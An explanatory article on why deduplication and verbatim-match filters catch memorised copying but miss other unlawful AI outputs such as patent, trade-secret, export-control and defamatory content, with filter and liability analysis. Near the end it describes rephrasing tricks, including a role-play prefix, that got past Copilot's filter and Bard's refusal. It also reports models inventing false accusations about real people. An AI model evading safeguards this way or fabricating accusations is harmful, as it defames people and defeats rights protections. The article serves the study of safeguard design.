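# Unlawful AI Outputs That Copyright Filters Miss

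## What do deduplication and verbatim-match filters catch?

Developers train large language models on enormous collections of text, much of it under copyright, and the models sometimes reproduce passages word for word. Two common countermeasures are deduplication and verbatim-match filters. Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data, which makes a model less likely to memorise them. A verbatim-match filter checks the model's output and blocks any passage that is identical, or nearly so, to text in a stored index.

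Deduplication and verbatim-match filters compare wording, so they are suited to catching copying and little else. An AI answer can break the law without repeating anyone's wording. It can describe a patented process in new sentences, reveal a trade secret, give export-controlled technical data to a foreign recipient, or accuse a real person of a crime that never happened.

### How a model writes, and what it memorises

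Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs real text through the model and adjusts its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

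No document sits inside the model as a file. For some passages, though, training makes the probabilities so lopsided that the model recites. Memorisation is this ability to reproduce particular training text or facts when prompted, and where confidential documents were in the training data it can extend to them too. The usual test takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50. Because generation involves chance, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, compute the probability of the exact continuation instead of trying once:

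$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would produce a whole 50-token continuation only about 0.5% of the time, since $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. The probability is far lower for ordinary text, so Cooper and colleagues treat anything above 0.1% as evidence of memorisation.

Developers can intervene at several points. A filter compares output with a list or an index. A classifier is a smaller AI system that judges whether a request or an answer belongs to a forbidden category, whatever its wording. A trained refusal comes from the model itself, which developers train further, after its main training, to decline certain requests. Retrieval is a source of material, not a safeguard. The system fetches documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model to work from, so an answer may contain text that was never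 in the training data. Deduplicating the training data does not affect that text.

### Deduplication

Web text contains more repetition than one might expect. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, even though its makers had already removed duplicate paragraphs.

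One deduplication procedure finds exact repeats by joining the whole collection into one long string and sorting all its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end, so the sorted suffixes of "banana" are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that begin alike end up next to each other, so a single pass down the list finds every repeated stretch. If two documents share a stretch of 50 tokens or more, the procedure deletes it from one of them.

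Exact search misses pages that differ only in a date or a place name, such as flight advertisements from one template. For these, Lee and colleagues cut each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and compare the two sets of runs. The measure is the Jaccard index: the number of runs the documents share, divided by the number of distinct runs in both together. Nobody can compare every pair among hundreds of millions of documents directly, so a technique called MinHash reduces each one to a signature of 9,000 hashes (a hash is a number that a fixed formula computes from a piece of text). Two documents with Jaccard index $s$ then come up as a possible match with probability

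$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

The probability rises steeply with $s$, from under 2% at $s = 0.6$ to 99.5% at $s = 0.8$. The procedure then compares pairs directly and counts them as duplicates if they are more than 80% similar, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. It groups the duplicates into clusters and removes the surplus copies.

Deduplicating the training data reduced copying more than tenfold. Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, which is small by present standards. They trained one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. In the first model's output, 1.926% of tokens belonged to a stretch of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents lowered this to 0.189%, and removing exact repeats lowered it to 0.138%.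 Neither method measurably reduced the model's quality.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) explains that deduplication removed so much of the copying because the rate at which a model regenerates a passage rises much faster than the number of times the passage is repeated in the training data. On average, a passage that occurred ten times came out about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once. A million samples from the model trained on ordinary data contained 1,427,212 different copied sequences of 400 characters, compared with 68,090 in a million samples from the model trained on deduplicated data.

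Some copying survives deduplication because someone has to decide what counts as a duplicate, a problem that more computing power does not remove. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that deduplicated models memorise less. It attributed the remaining memorisation to the fact that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes must be imperfect, and that different, equally valid definitions of a duplicate catch different things. Kandpal and colleagues called detecting passages with similar meaning but different words a challenging open problem. Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything in place, and a model can memorise that copy, although it rarely does.

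### The verbatim-match filter

A verbatim-match filter is meant to catch what deduplication misses. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete design for one, called MemFree. The developer splits the protected text into overlapping runs of $k$ tokens and stores every run in an index. During generation, the filter adds each candidate for the next token to the last $k-1$ tokens and looks up the resulting run. If the index contains that run, the filter sets the candidate's probability to zero and the model picks another token. One lookup per candidate is enough because all the earlier runs have already passed.

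Suppose $k = 4$, each word is one token, and the index holds the sentence "The heron waited beside the frozen canal until dawn." Its nine words give six runs, from "The heron waited beside" to "frozen canal until dawn". A model that has memorised the sentence generates "The heron waited", but the filter blocks "beside" because it would complete a stored run. The model outputs its next candidate, "near", instead. The words "the frozen canal" then pass, since every run that contains "near" is new. The filter blocks "until", which would complete the stored run "the frozen canal until", so the model outputs "till", and "dawn" passes. The result, "The heron waited near the frozen canal till dawn", keeps seven of the original's nine words but shares no run of four with it.

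A small $k$ makes the filter block everyday phrases that nobody owns, while a large $k$ lets short but distinctive passages through. Ippolito and colleagues set $k$ to ten tokens.

Storing every run of a training collection word for word would take too much memory, and for this they used a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. It starts as a row of $m$ bits, all zero. To add a run, $h$ different hash functions each turn it into a position in the row, and the bits at those positions become 1. To look up a run, the software computes the same $h$ positions. A single zero there proves that nobody ever added the run. If all the bits are 1, the run is probably in the set, but other runs may have switched on those bits between them. So a Bloom filter never misses a run that it holds, and now and then reports one that it does not. With $N$ runs stored, the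 probability of such a false positive is about

$$\left(1 - e^{-hN/m}\right)^h$$

and with the best choice of $h$, which is $(m/N)\ln 2$, this becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{m}{N}(\ln 2)^2\right)$$

Ten bits per stored run give a false positive in about 0.8% of lookups, and twenty bits in about 0.007%. An answer of 500 tokens needs at least 500 lookups, so nearly every innocent answer of that length would trigger the filter at ten bits per run, compared with about one in thirty at twenty bits. MemFree changes only one word after a false positive, but a filter that discards the whole answer after a match would discard nearly all of these innocent answers at ten bits per run.

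GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, has the best documented filter in commercial use. The filter works on whole suggestions. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the option to block matches was introduced in June 2022 and applied to suggestions with 150 or more characters matching public code, ignoring spaces. The threshold has hardly changed. Salva's *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot* puts it at 65 or more lexemes (the names, symbols and keywords that make up code), or about 150 characters. A customer who sets the filter to "Block" never sees a matching suggestion over that limit, and GitHub's contractual protection against copyright claims depends on this setting.

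According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. The index excludes private repositories and code published elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it every few months. Typically, fewer than 1% of suggestions match. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that Copilot's coding agent, which works through programming tasks on its own, cannot block matching code. Even when a customer has chosen "Block", the agent delivers the code and logs the match with a link to the original.

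### Near-copies, and passages removed from the data

Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree largely to find out what a filter with no misses would achieve. They tested it on four models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public text collection of about 800 gigabytes. Because models mostly memorise repeated text, the filter's index held only the ten-token runs that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, which made it 1.6 gigabytes instead of 40.5. The filter stopped every exact match to a run in that index.

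The model still produced memorised content with the filter on. The filter made continuations much less similar to the originals overall, especially for passages that appear many times in the Pile, but a reader would still call some of them copies. These differed from the source in spelling, punctuation, capitals or spacing, or had "&" for "and". The heron sentence shows how this happens. When the filter removes a token, the next most probable token is often a trivial variant of it, and the most probable continuation is then the memorised passage again. Copilot's own filter let altered copies through in the same way when Ippolito and colleagues tried it.

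This also means that counts of exact copies understate memorisation. When Ippolito and colleagues also counted close matches, the memorised share of their test passages rose, at most to twice the exact-match figure. They warned that their cut-off for a close match was rough and probably included some passages it shouldn't have and missed others. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) later used a better method and also found substantially more memorisation when near-copies were counted.

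A model can recite a passage that its developer deleted from the data before training it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by training models twice. They first trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and noted each case where it completed the next 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, did this for 151,598 passages. They deleted all of these from the data and trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

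The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Liu and colleagues then deleted any stretch that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, and the figure fell to about 1%.

For each passage they examined among the surviving 40%, Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates still in the data, with differences just large enough to escape an exact search. Most of the last 1% were patterns that any competent model can continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. They saw no case of a model producing a substantial text from scratch. In a second experiment, they trained existing models further on garbled versions of a recent article. None of these versions shared a run of text of the chosen length with the article, but the models still learned to produce it. So even when string matching finds no copy of a text in the training data, a model may have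 learned the text from altered copies.

Comparing meanings instead of strings would close some of this gap, but *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) dismisses that as requiring too much computation for collections of trillions of tokens.

### Copying by recent models

In ordinary use, recent models copy little. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the output of three open models, the largest being OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, against their complete training data. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, or one close in subject to the training data, the longest stretch an output shared with the data averaged 13 to 18 tokens. It averaged 25 to 32 tokens when the prompt was the opening of a real training document. Complete copies of 50 tokens or more made up 0.14%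 to 0.52% of outputs for these document openings and at most 0.03% for the other prompts.

The exception was prompts that were empty or held a single common word. With these, the models mostly copied as much as they did with real openings, or more. But the copied text was largely licences, code and templates, which occur many times in the data. This fits what Kandpal and colleagues had found on much smaller models, and stricter deduplication would remove this kind of text.

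*Mimir* (2026) used the same method to audit a model with under two billion parameters, trained on permissible data, and found even less verbatim matching. Ordinary prompts almost never produced matches of 50 tokens or more. Even when the model was prompted with training text, the audit found such matches in only 847 of about 141 million documents. Neither study used an output filter, so the low figures reflect only the data and the training.

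However, averages hide the works that matter most in court. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on 14 models with public parameters, covering the full length of 200 books and starting a new 100-token window every ten characters. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Commercial services add safeguards, which help unevenly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models from 2025. Most of its tests recovered 10% or less of the book, but one model produced nearly the whole text of two copyrighted books. Famous books are probably the hardest case for deduplication, because the web contains many quotations and pirated copies of them, few of which are identical.

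Newer methods try to reduce copying without an index. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, run two models side by side: a capable one trained on mixed data, and a small "safe" one trained only on openly licensed text. At each step they combine the two sets of probabilities,

$$p^* \propto p_{\text{safe}}^{\,w} \; p_{\text{capable}}^{\,1-w}$$

and choose the weight $w$ so that the result strays from the safe model by no more than a fixed allowance. Where the capable model starts to recite, the two disagree sharply, the allowance runs out, and the safe model takes over. On excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, and with Llama 3.1 70B it cost about a tenth more computing.

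*CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of such methods with refusals and classifiers. The researchers made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model memorise five old novels, then tried three defences on it. They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the original's words that the model returns in long, almost exact blocks.

| Defence | Near-verbatim recall | Main side effect |
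|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | – |
| Steering each token away from a small model trained on the novels | 0.192–0.203 | Few broken answers (0–2%), but stronger steering stopped helping |
| Trained refusal | 0.002 | 58% of answers to factual questions degenerated into loops |
| Classifier on the model's internal signals | 0.029 | Broad refusal |

The classifier runs before the model writes anything, so it has no output to match. At the setting Alshehyari and colleagues chose, it caught 87% of the requests it should have stopped and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the harmless ones. It also stopped 84% of the questions asking the model to retell a scene in its own words, a kind of request that no verbatim-match filter is designed to catch. The trained refusal suppressed copying best but did the most damage. The amount of damage varied by model, and on Mistral 7B, which is from another model family,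 10% to 14% of answers were degenerate.

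## Why can a text-matching filter not detect other kinds of unlawful output?

A verbatim-match filter has only two things to work with, the answer and an index of stored text. It can catch an unlawful answer only if three conditions hold:

1. A copy of the protected item exists, and whoever runs the filter can store it.
2. The harm lies in the wording, so the same content in different words would be harmless.
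3. The text alone settles whether the answer is lawful. It makes no difference who receives the answer, whether it is true, or what people do with it.

Copyright comes close to meeting all three. Publishers can supply the books, infringement is largely a matter of repeating an author's words, and a chapter reproduced word for word is usually a copy no matter who asked for it. But a close paraphrase can also infringe, and a licence or the US fair use exception can make an exact copy lawful.

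The requirement that the text settle the matter is the hardest to get around, because a filter that looks only at text has to treat identical answers identically. Suppose a model gives the same answer 1,000 times, and 300 of those times are unlawful because of who received it. The filter can pass them all and be wrong 300 times, or block them all and be wrong 700 times. In general, if a share $q$ of the occurrences is unlawful, the filter's share of errors on that answer is at least

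$$\min(q,\; 1-q)$$

Better analysis of the text cannot lower this figure. Only information from outside the text can.

### Patents, trade secrets, exports and defamation

| Law | What is unlawful, in short | Is there a copy to store? | Is the harm in the wording? | Does the text settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright (for comparison) | Copying protected expression without permission or a legal exception | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
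| Patent | Making, using, selling, offering to sell or importing a claimed invention without the owner's permission while the patent is in force | Yes, patents are public | No, in the invention | No, it depends on what someone does |
| Trade secret | Acquiring, disclosing or using another's valuable secret, knowing or having reason to know that it came from theft, deceit or a breach of confidence | Usually only the owner has one | No, in the information | No, it depends on how the information was obtained and whether it is still secret |
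| Export control | Releasing controlled technical data to a foreign recipient without a required licence | Rarely, outside the organisations that hold the data | No, in the information | No, it depends on the recipient |
| Defamation | Communicating to someone else a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or company that harms reputation | Not of a newly invented accusation | No, in the meaning | No, it depends on the truth |

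*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, treats memorised facts and algorithms separately from memorised wording. In the lower four rows, the harm comes from facts, methods and accusations, which stay the same when the wording changes. For the first three of these laws, a match with public text is often a sign that the answer is lawful.

Patents are the clearest case. US patents are public, so a developer could easily index them all, but the filter would then block the wrong answers. The U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent* section lists five infringing acts: making, using, offering to sell, selling and importing the invention. Quoting the patent is not one of them. The University of Iowa's *Claim Construction and Infringement* explains that the patent's claims define the invention. If an engineer asks a model to recite a claim word for word, the answer is lawful, but the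 filter would block it. The filter would pass an answer that sets out the same process in new sentences. If a factory then carries out that process without permission, the factory infringes, and so does anyone who actively induced it to.

A text-matching filter usually has no copy of a trade secret to match against. A company can index its own confidential documents for a system that it runs itself, but the developer of a public chatbot cannot index every company's secrets. Rewording a secret would not make its disclosure harmless either. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, warns that even information an employee has merely memorised may be a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for trade secret law, reverse engineering and independent derivation are proper ways to learn a secret, so one person may lawfully publish a formula that another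 may not, even in the same words. Information that is generally known is not a trade secret, so a match with widely read public text is evidence against a violation, although a leaked document can sit on an obscure web page before its contents are generally known.

Export controls work similarly. A deemed export is a release of controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, an oral briefing or a site visit can be one, so the wording doesn't matter. Published information is generally exempt. For dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, the *Published* section of the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations) exempts unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. For military items, the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified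 Defense Articles* exempts information in the public domain.

Some published material is still subject to export controls, including some encryption software and files posted online that are ready to load into a machine that makes firearms. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* states that information in published patents is exempt from the dual-use rules unless a secrecy order covers the invention. A model that recites a published patent therefore usually breaks neither patent law nor the dual-use rules. But an original explanation of unpublished engineering data can break export law even if it shares no phrase with any indexed text.

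A text-matching filter often has nothing to match in a defamatory output, because the accusation did not exist until the model generated it. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report that an early ChatGPT model said Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, when he had only written about the subject. They explain that when a model has seen little about a person, it may produce a statistical "best guess" from associations like this one, including invented quotations and newspaper articles.

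Output that matches existing text can also be harmful or unlawful. Henderson and colleagues describe a Google search result that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with text taken directly from a web page's list of things *not* to do. The Volokh Conspiracy post *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?* explains that a writer who accurately reports one person's false accusation of armed robbery against another can often be liable for defamation, even if the writer names the accuser. Yet the same accusation can be lawful to repeat in a different context. In *Petro-Lubricant Testing Laboratories, Inc. v. Adelman*, the New Jersey Supreme Court protected an online article because it was a full, fair and accurate account of a complaint filed in court.

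### Matching meaning instead of words

One might object that all this counts only against crude filters, and that a better one would compare meanings. The usual tool for this is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter computes an embedding $b$ for each protected item in advance. It then computes an embedding $a$ for each answer, and blocks the answer if the similarity

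$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

exceeds some threshold. The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and tends to be much lower for unrelated passages. A paraphrase or a translation can score high without sharing any run of words with the original. Liu objected to the cost of doing this for trillions of tokens of training data, but an index of patent claims, or of one company's confidential files, is far smaller.

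*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) describes a related method that works inside the model and needs no external filter. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's internal state as a larger set of signals, most of which have roughly one meaning each. The method identifies the signals associated with copyrighted material and clamps them while the model writes. On standard benchmarks, this reduced infringement without making the model less useful in general.

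If a filter compares meanings instead of text, the harm mostly no longer has to lie in the wording for the filter to detect it. This helps substantially with patents and with a company's own secrets, because in both cases the filter can store something to compare against. It does not help a public chatbot that has no copy of a secret or of controlled data, or help detect an accusation that nobody has made before. The filter also still has no information about who receives the answer, whether it is true, or how it will be used.

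Even where a copy exists to compare against, similarity is a poor substitute for the legal test. A process that lacks one element of a patent claim may fall outside the claim, but a filter would score its description nearly as high as that of a process with every element. "The director was convicted of fraud" and "The director was acquitted of fraud" are similar sentences with opposite legal significance.

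A classifier can detect more than a text-matching filter because it learns a category from examples and does not need a copy of the particular item. It can recognise that an answer accuses a named person of a crime or explains missile guidance in detail. But the text does not show whether the accusation is true or whether the reader is a foreign national. To determine that, the system needs a reliable source about the person or proof of who the user is.

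In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that for some bans, no filter that must judge an output in advance can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. They call a filter that does both an exact guard. If a model can produce any finite string, exact guards are possible for all decidable bans and for no others. A ban is decidable if some algorithm can always tell correctly whether an output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, since a program can search the output for each phrase.

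A ban on computer programs that perform some harmful action is undecidable. A program can first run an arbitrary computation and perform the harmful action only if that computation finishes. A guard that classified all such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any given computation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Amer and colleagues prove that a ban on false statements of arithmetic is also undecidable, as is a ban on messages that would lead an idealised reader, who carries out every instruction exactly, to do harm. For each of these bans, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs, so a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

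This result is weaker than it may sound. Real models stop at a maximum length, so an exact guard is possible in principle, and the infinitely many errors may all fall on outputs that nobody ever sees. The theorem also does not cover whether a particular director committed fraud. A filter gets that wrong because it lacks evidence, which more computation would not supply. But Amer and colleagues sensibly conclude that a rule defined by meaning or effect should state how many errors it tolerates, in what kind of use and against what kind of adversary.

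### Screening a billion answers

Small error rates can produce a large number of errors when unlawful answers are rare. The figures in this example are assumed, to keep the arithmetic easy. A service gives a billion answers a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is unlawful. A safeguard catches 99% of the unlawful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones.

There are then 10,000 unlawful answers a day. The safeguard catches 9,900 and misses 100. It also blocks 1% of the 999,990,000 lawful answers, or about 10 million. Only about one block in a thousand is correct. Reviewing every block for a minute each would take about 21,000 people working eight hours a day.

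If $r$ is the share of answers that are unlawful, $c$ the share of those that the safeguard catches, and $f$ the false alarm rate, the proportion of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{rc}{rc + (1-r)f}$$

With the other assumptions unchanged, lower false alarm rates give these results:

| Assumed false alarm rate | Lawful answers blocked per day | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 million | 1 in 1,011 |
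| 0.1% | about 1 million | 1 in 102 |
| 0.05% | about 500,000 | 1 in 52 |
| 0.001% | about 10,000 | 1 in 2 |

A developer has achieved the rate in the 0.05% row in practice, though for a different kind of harm. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that guards mainly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month of real traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The previous version had raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. A classifier for trade secrets or defamation may not do as well, because the text of an answer reveals much less about whether it breaks those laws.

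Screening less traffic helps. Suppose an engineering firm's internal assistant handles so much military work that 1 answer in 100 would be unlawful without a check. With the original 99% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, half of its blocks would be correct, compared with one in a thousand for the public service. A 1% false alarm rate might also be tolerable if a false alarm only leads to an extra check of the sources or a request to confirm the user's identity, but much less so if the user gets no answer.

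Large developers save money by screening in stages. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, gives the example of OpenAI, which uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a slower reasoning model to assess. Anthropic's newer system also starts with a low-compute check of all traffic. Suppose the safeguard in the example passes what it flags to a second one with the same error rates, and the two make their mistakes independently. The second would examine only about 1% of the traffic. Wrongly blocked answers would fall from about 10 million to about 100,000, and roughly one block in eleven would be correct. Missed answers would rise from 100 to 199, because the second safeguard never receives the answers the first let through. In practice, classifiers often make mistakes on the same answers, so the gain would be smaller.

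### How to judge a safeguard

Judging a safeguard requires knowing what information it depends on, how often it is wrong, what it costs per answer, and whether it still works when users rephrase their requests.

However accurate its text analysis, a safeguard cannot work without the information needed to judge whether an output is unlawful. A check for patent infringement needs the patent's claims and some idea of what the user will do. A check for trade secrets needs information about what is secret and who may have it. An export control check depends on the classification of the data and the recipient's nationality and location, and a defamation check depends on facts about the person described.

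*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) separates the chance that harmful content passes (the miss rate) from the chance that harmless content is blocked (the false alarm rate), and counts delay as a further burden on users. It also measures how much less useful answers become after filtering, which matters for safeguards that rewrite answers, because they can remove correct and lawful detail without blocking anything. Neither error rate means much alone, since a filter can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything or a false alarm rate of zero by blocking nothing.

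A developer may use a safeguard on only some traffic if using it on all traffic costs too much. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, while the newer system adds about 1%. Looking up sources, checking identities or asking a lawyer costs more per answer, so these steps are more practical for the small fraction of answers that a cheap check has flagged.

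Rephrasing can defeat safeguards that work well on ordinary requests. Ippolito and colleagues got memorised code past Copilot's filter by prompting it to use different variable names. Trained refusals have failed similarly. In 2023 Google's Bard declined to answer when asked what Peter Henderson was accused of, but Henderson and colleagues found that starting the request with "Be a great private investigator" produced detailed false allegations of academic misconduct.

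Average error rates can hide this weakness. Amer and colleagues point out that if a share $\alpha$ of requests comes from people trying to get past the safeguard, who succeed with probability $\sigma$ and do at least $\lambda$ damage each time they succeed, then the expected damage per request is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. Reducing misses on ordinary traffic does not lower this bound unless it also reduces $\sigma$.

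## Can an AI answer infringe a patent, and can answers be checked against patents?

An AI answer by itself rarely infringes a US patent, because infringement requires an act such as making a product or carrying out a process. A user who follows the answer may infringe, and so may a provider whose own software agent carries out the process. Software can check technical descriptions against patents, but in tests published in October 2026, the best AI systems found and flagged every infringed patent in only 55% of cases.

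### What a claim covers

Checking an answer against a patent means comparing it with the patent's numbered claims. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) divides a claim into three parts. The preamble names the technical field, the transitional phrase determines how open the claim is to additional elements, and the body lists the elements of the invention. If the transitional phrase is "comprising", the claim covers anything that has all the listed elements, even if it has others. If the phrase is "consisting of", the claim generally doesn't cover a product with an additional element.

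A product or process infringes a claim only if it has every element. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the product has element $i$ and 0 if it does not. The product then infringes a claim with $n$ elements only if

$$e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_n = 1$$

and a single missing element makes the result 0.

Competitors could exploit this rule by swapping one part for a trivial substitute, so US courts also apply the doctrine of equivalents. Under the usual test, an element counts as present if the product has a substitute that performs the same function in the same way with the same result. This comparison also goes element by element, so overall similarity is not enough (Perritt, 2025, *Patenting an AI-Generated Infringement Detector*). Patent owners normally cannot use the doctrine to reclaim what they gave up by narrowing a claim during examination, a limit called prosecution history estoppel.

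Independent invention is no defence to patent infringement, and a person can infringe a patent without knowing that it exists. Perritt notes that copyright and trade secret law differ on this point. Showing that a model never saw the patent would therefore not protect its developer, and deleting patents from the training data would not make the output safe. The U.S. Code gives a narrow defence to some businesses that were already using an invention commercially.

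### One claim, three programs

Suppose a patent contains this invented claim:

> A method of watering a field, comprising: (a) measuring the soil moisture in each of several zones; (b) opening a valve in each zone where the moisture is below a set level; and (c) closing each opened valve after a time calculated from the moisture measured in that zone.

A farmer asks a chatbot for a script to run some sprinklers, and the model writes one from scratch:

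```python
for bed in beds:
    reading = probe(bed)
    if reading < 30:
        tap(bed).on()
        wait(minutes=2 * (30 - reading))
        tap(bed).off()
```

The model could just as easily have written `wait(minutes=10)` in the fifth line. Patent lawyers compare a claim with a product in a table called a claim chart, and for these two scripts it looks like this:

| Element | Script with a calculated time | Script with a fixed time |
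|---|---|---|
| (a) Measure moisture in each zone | Yes, `probe(bed)` | Yes, `probe(bed)` |
| (b) Open a valve where moisture is low | Yes, `tap(bed).on()` below 30 | Yes, `tap(bed).on()` below 30 |
| (c) Close it after a time calculated from the moisture | Yes, two minutes for each point below 30 | No, ten minutes whatever the reading |

A farm that runs the script with the calculated time carries out the whole method, although the script shares hardly a word with the claim. Adding a line that emails the farmer a log would not change this, because the claim uses "comprising". The script with the fixed time lacks element (c), so running it does not literally infringe. The doctrine of equivalents probably would not help the patent owner either, because a fixed time gives damp and dry beds the same amount of water, which is a different result. The two scripts differ in only one line, so their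 similarity scores would be nearly the same.

A script that keeps reading the probe and closes the tap when the soil reaches 30 is harder to judge. Like the patented method, it delivers the right amount of water to each bed, but it measures repeatedly instead of calculating a time in advance. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether that is the "same way". If the patent owner had added element (c) during examination to get round an earlier patent, estoppel might settle the question in the farmer's favour. A checker would need the patent office's file as well as the patent to find out whether that had happened.

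### Who infringes, and when

Under the U.S. Code, anyone who makes, uses or sells a patented invention infringes directly, even without knowing about the patent. Someone who induces another person to infringe is liable only with knowledge. Contributory infringement also requires knowledge. It means selling or importing a material part of the invention, or something for use in a patented process, while knowing that it is specially made for infringement. It does not cover ordinary goods with substantial lawful uses.

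Knowledge is hard to prove against people outside the patent system. *Digital Patent Infringement in an Era of 3D Printing* (Holbrook and Osborn, 2015) explains that a patent number on a product does not prove knowledge if the accused never noticed it. An inducer must also know that the acts infringe, so a good-faith belief that they do not can be a defence. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, but only if the accused actually believed that infringement was highly probable. A belief that the patent is invalid has been no defence since the Supreme Court decided *Commil v. Cisco* (2015).

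An answer that explains the watering method therefore does not infringe. A blueprint of a patented device does not infringe a claim to the device, and Holbrook and Osborn add that someone who invents a way of making aspirin can infringe only once a plant exists and the method is in use. A reader who waters a field as the answer describes would infringe, but the chatbot's provider would induce that infringement only if it knew about both the patent and the infringement and actively encouraged the infringement. A provider that generates millions of answers without knowing their purpose will rarely meet those conditions.

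A business that passes the answer on faces more legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Invisible AI Patent Risks Your Legal Team Is Probably Missing* (2026), Gregory Kline, a lawyer at the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, imagines an employee who asks a chatbot for a method and puts it in a product's user manual. Six months after the product ships, a patent owner sends the company a letter. The company is liable for its own use of the method before the letter arrived, even though it didn't know about the patent. If it keeps distributing the manual after that, it may also be inducing its customers to infringe. Kline argues persuasively that nobody notices in time because a chatbot's answer reads like advice from a colleague, without the names and references that prompt questions about a journal article or a patent search result.

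A user who runs chatbot code that carries out a patented process infringes the patent directly. US law has no general exemption for private use, so this applies to a home gardener as much as to a farm. Saving the code may be enough to infringe if the patent also claims a storage medium that holds the program, as many software patents do. The provider is further from the infringing act. In *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), a case about supplying software for use abroad, the Supreme Court likened code in the abstract to a blueprint and held that only a physical copy could be a component of a patented invention.

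The provider's position is much weaker when its own agent runs the code. If the provider's servers carry out every step of a patented process, the provider may be a direct infringer, even if it did not know about the patent. Erik Milch and Edward Wang, two litigators writing on LexBlog, ask whether the developer, the user or the AI system should be liable for software that an AI system writes and executes autonomously. An AI system has no legal personality, so in practice the choice is between the developer and the user. That choice may be difficult when the steps are split between them. In the watering example, the provider's agent would do the calculation while the farm's equipment measured the soil and opened the valves, and US courts hold someone liable for directly infringing a patented method only if all its steps are attributable to that party.

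### Design files

A design file for a 3D printer comes closer to being the product. Holbrook and Osborn give the example of a patented rocket fuel injector and a computer-aided design (CAD) file that will print it with no further assembly. Anyone who prints the injector infringes the patent, but they can do so at home or in an office, where the patent owner may never find them, so the owner would prefer to pursue whoever supplies the file. An AI system that generates print-ready files from a written request would raise the same problem.

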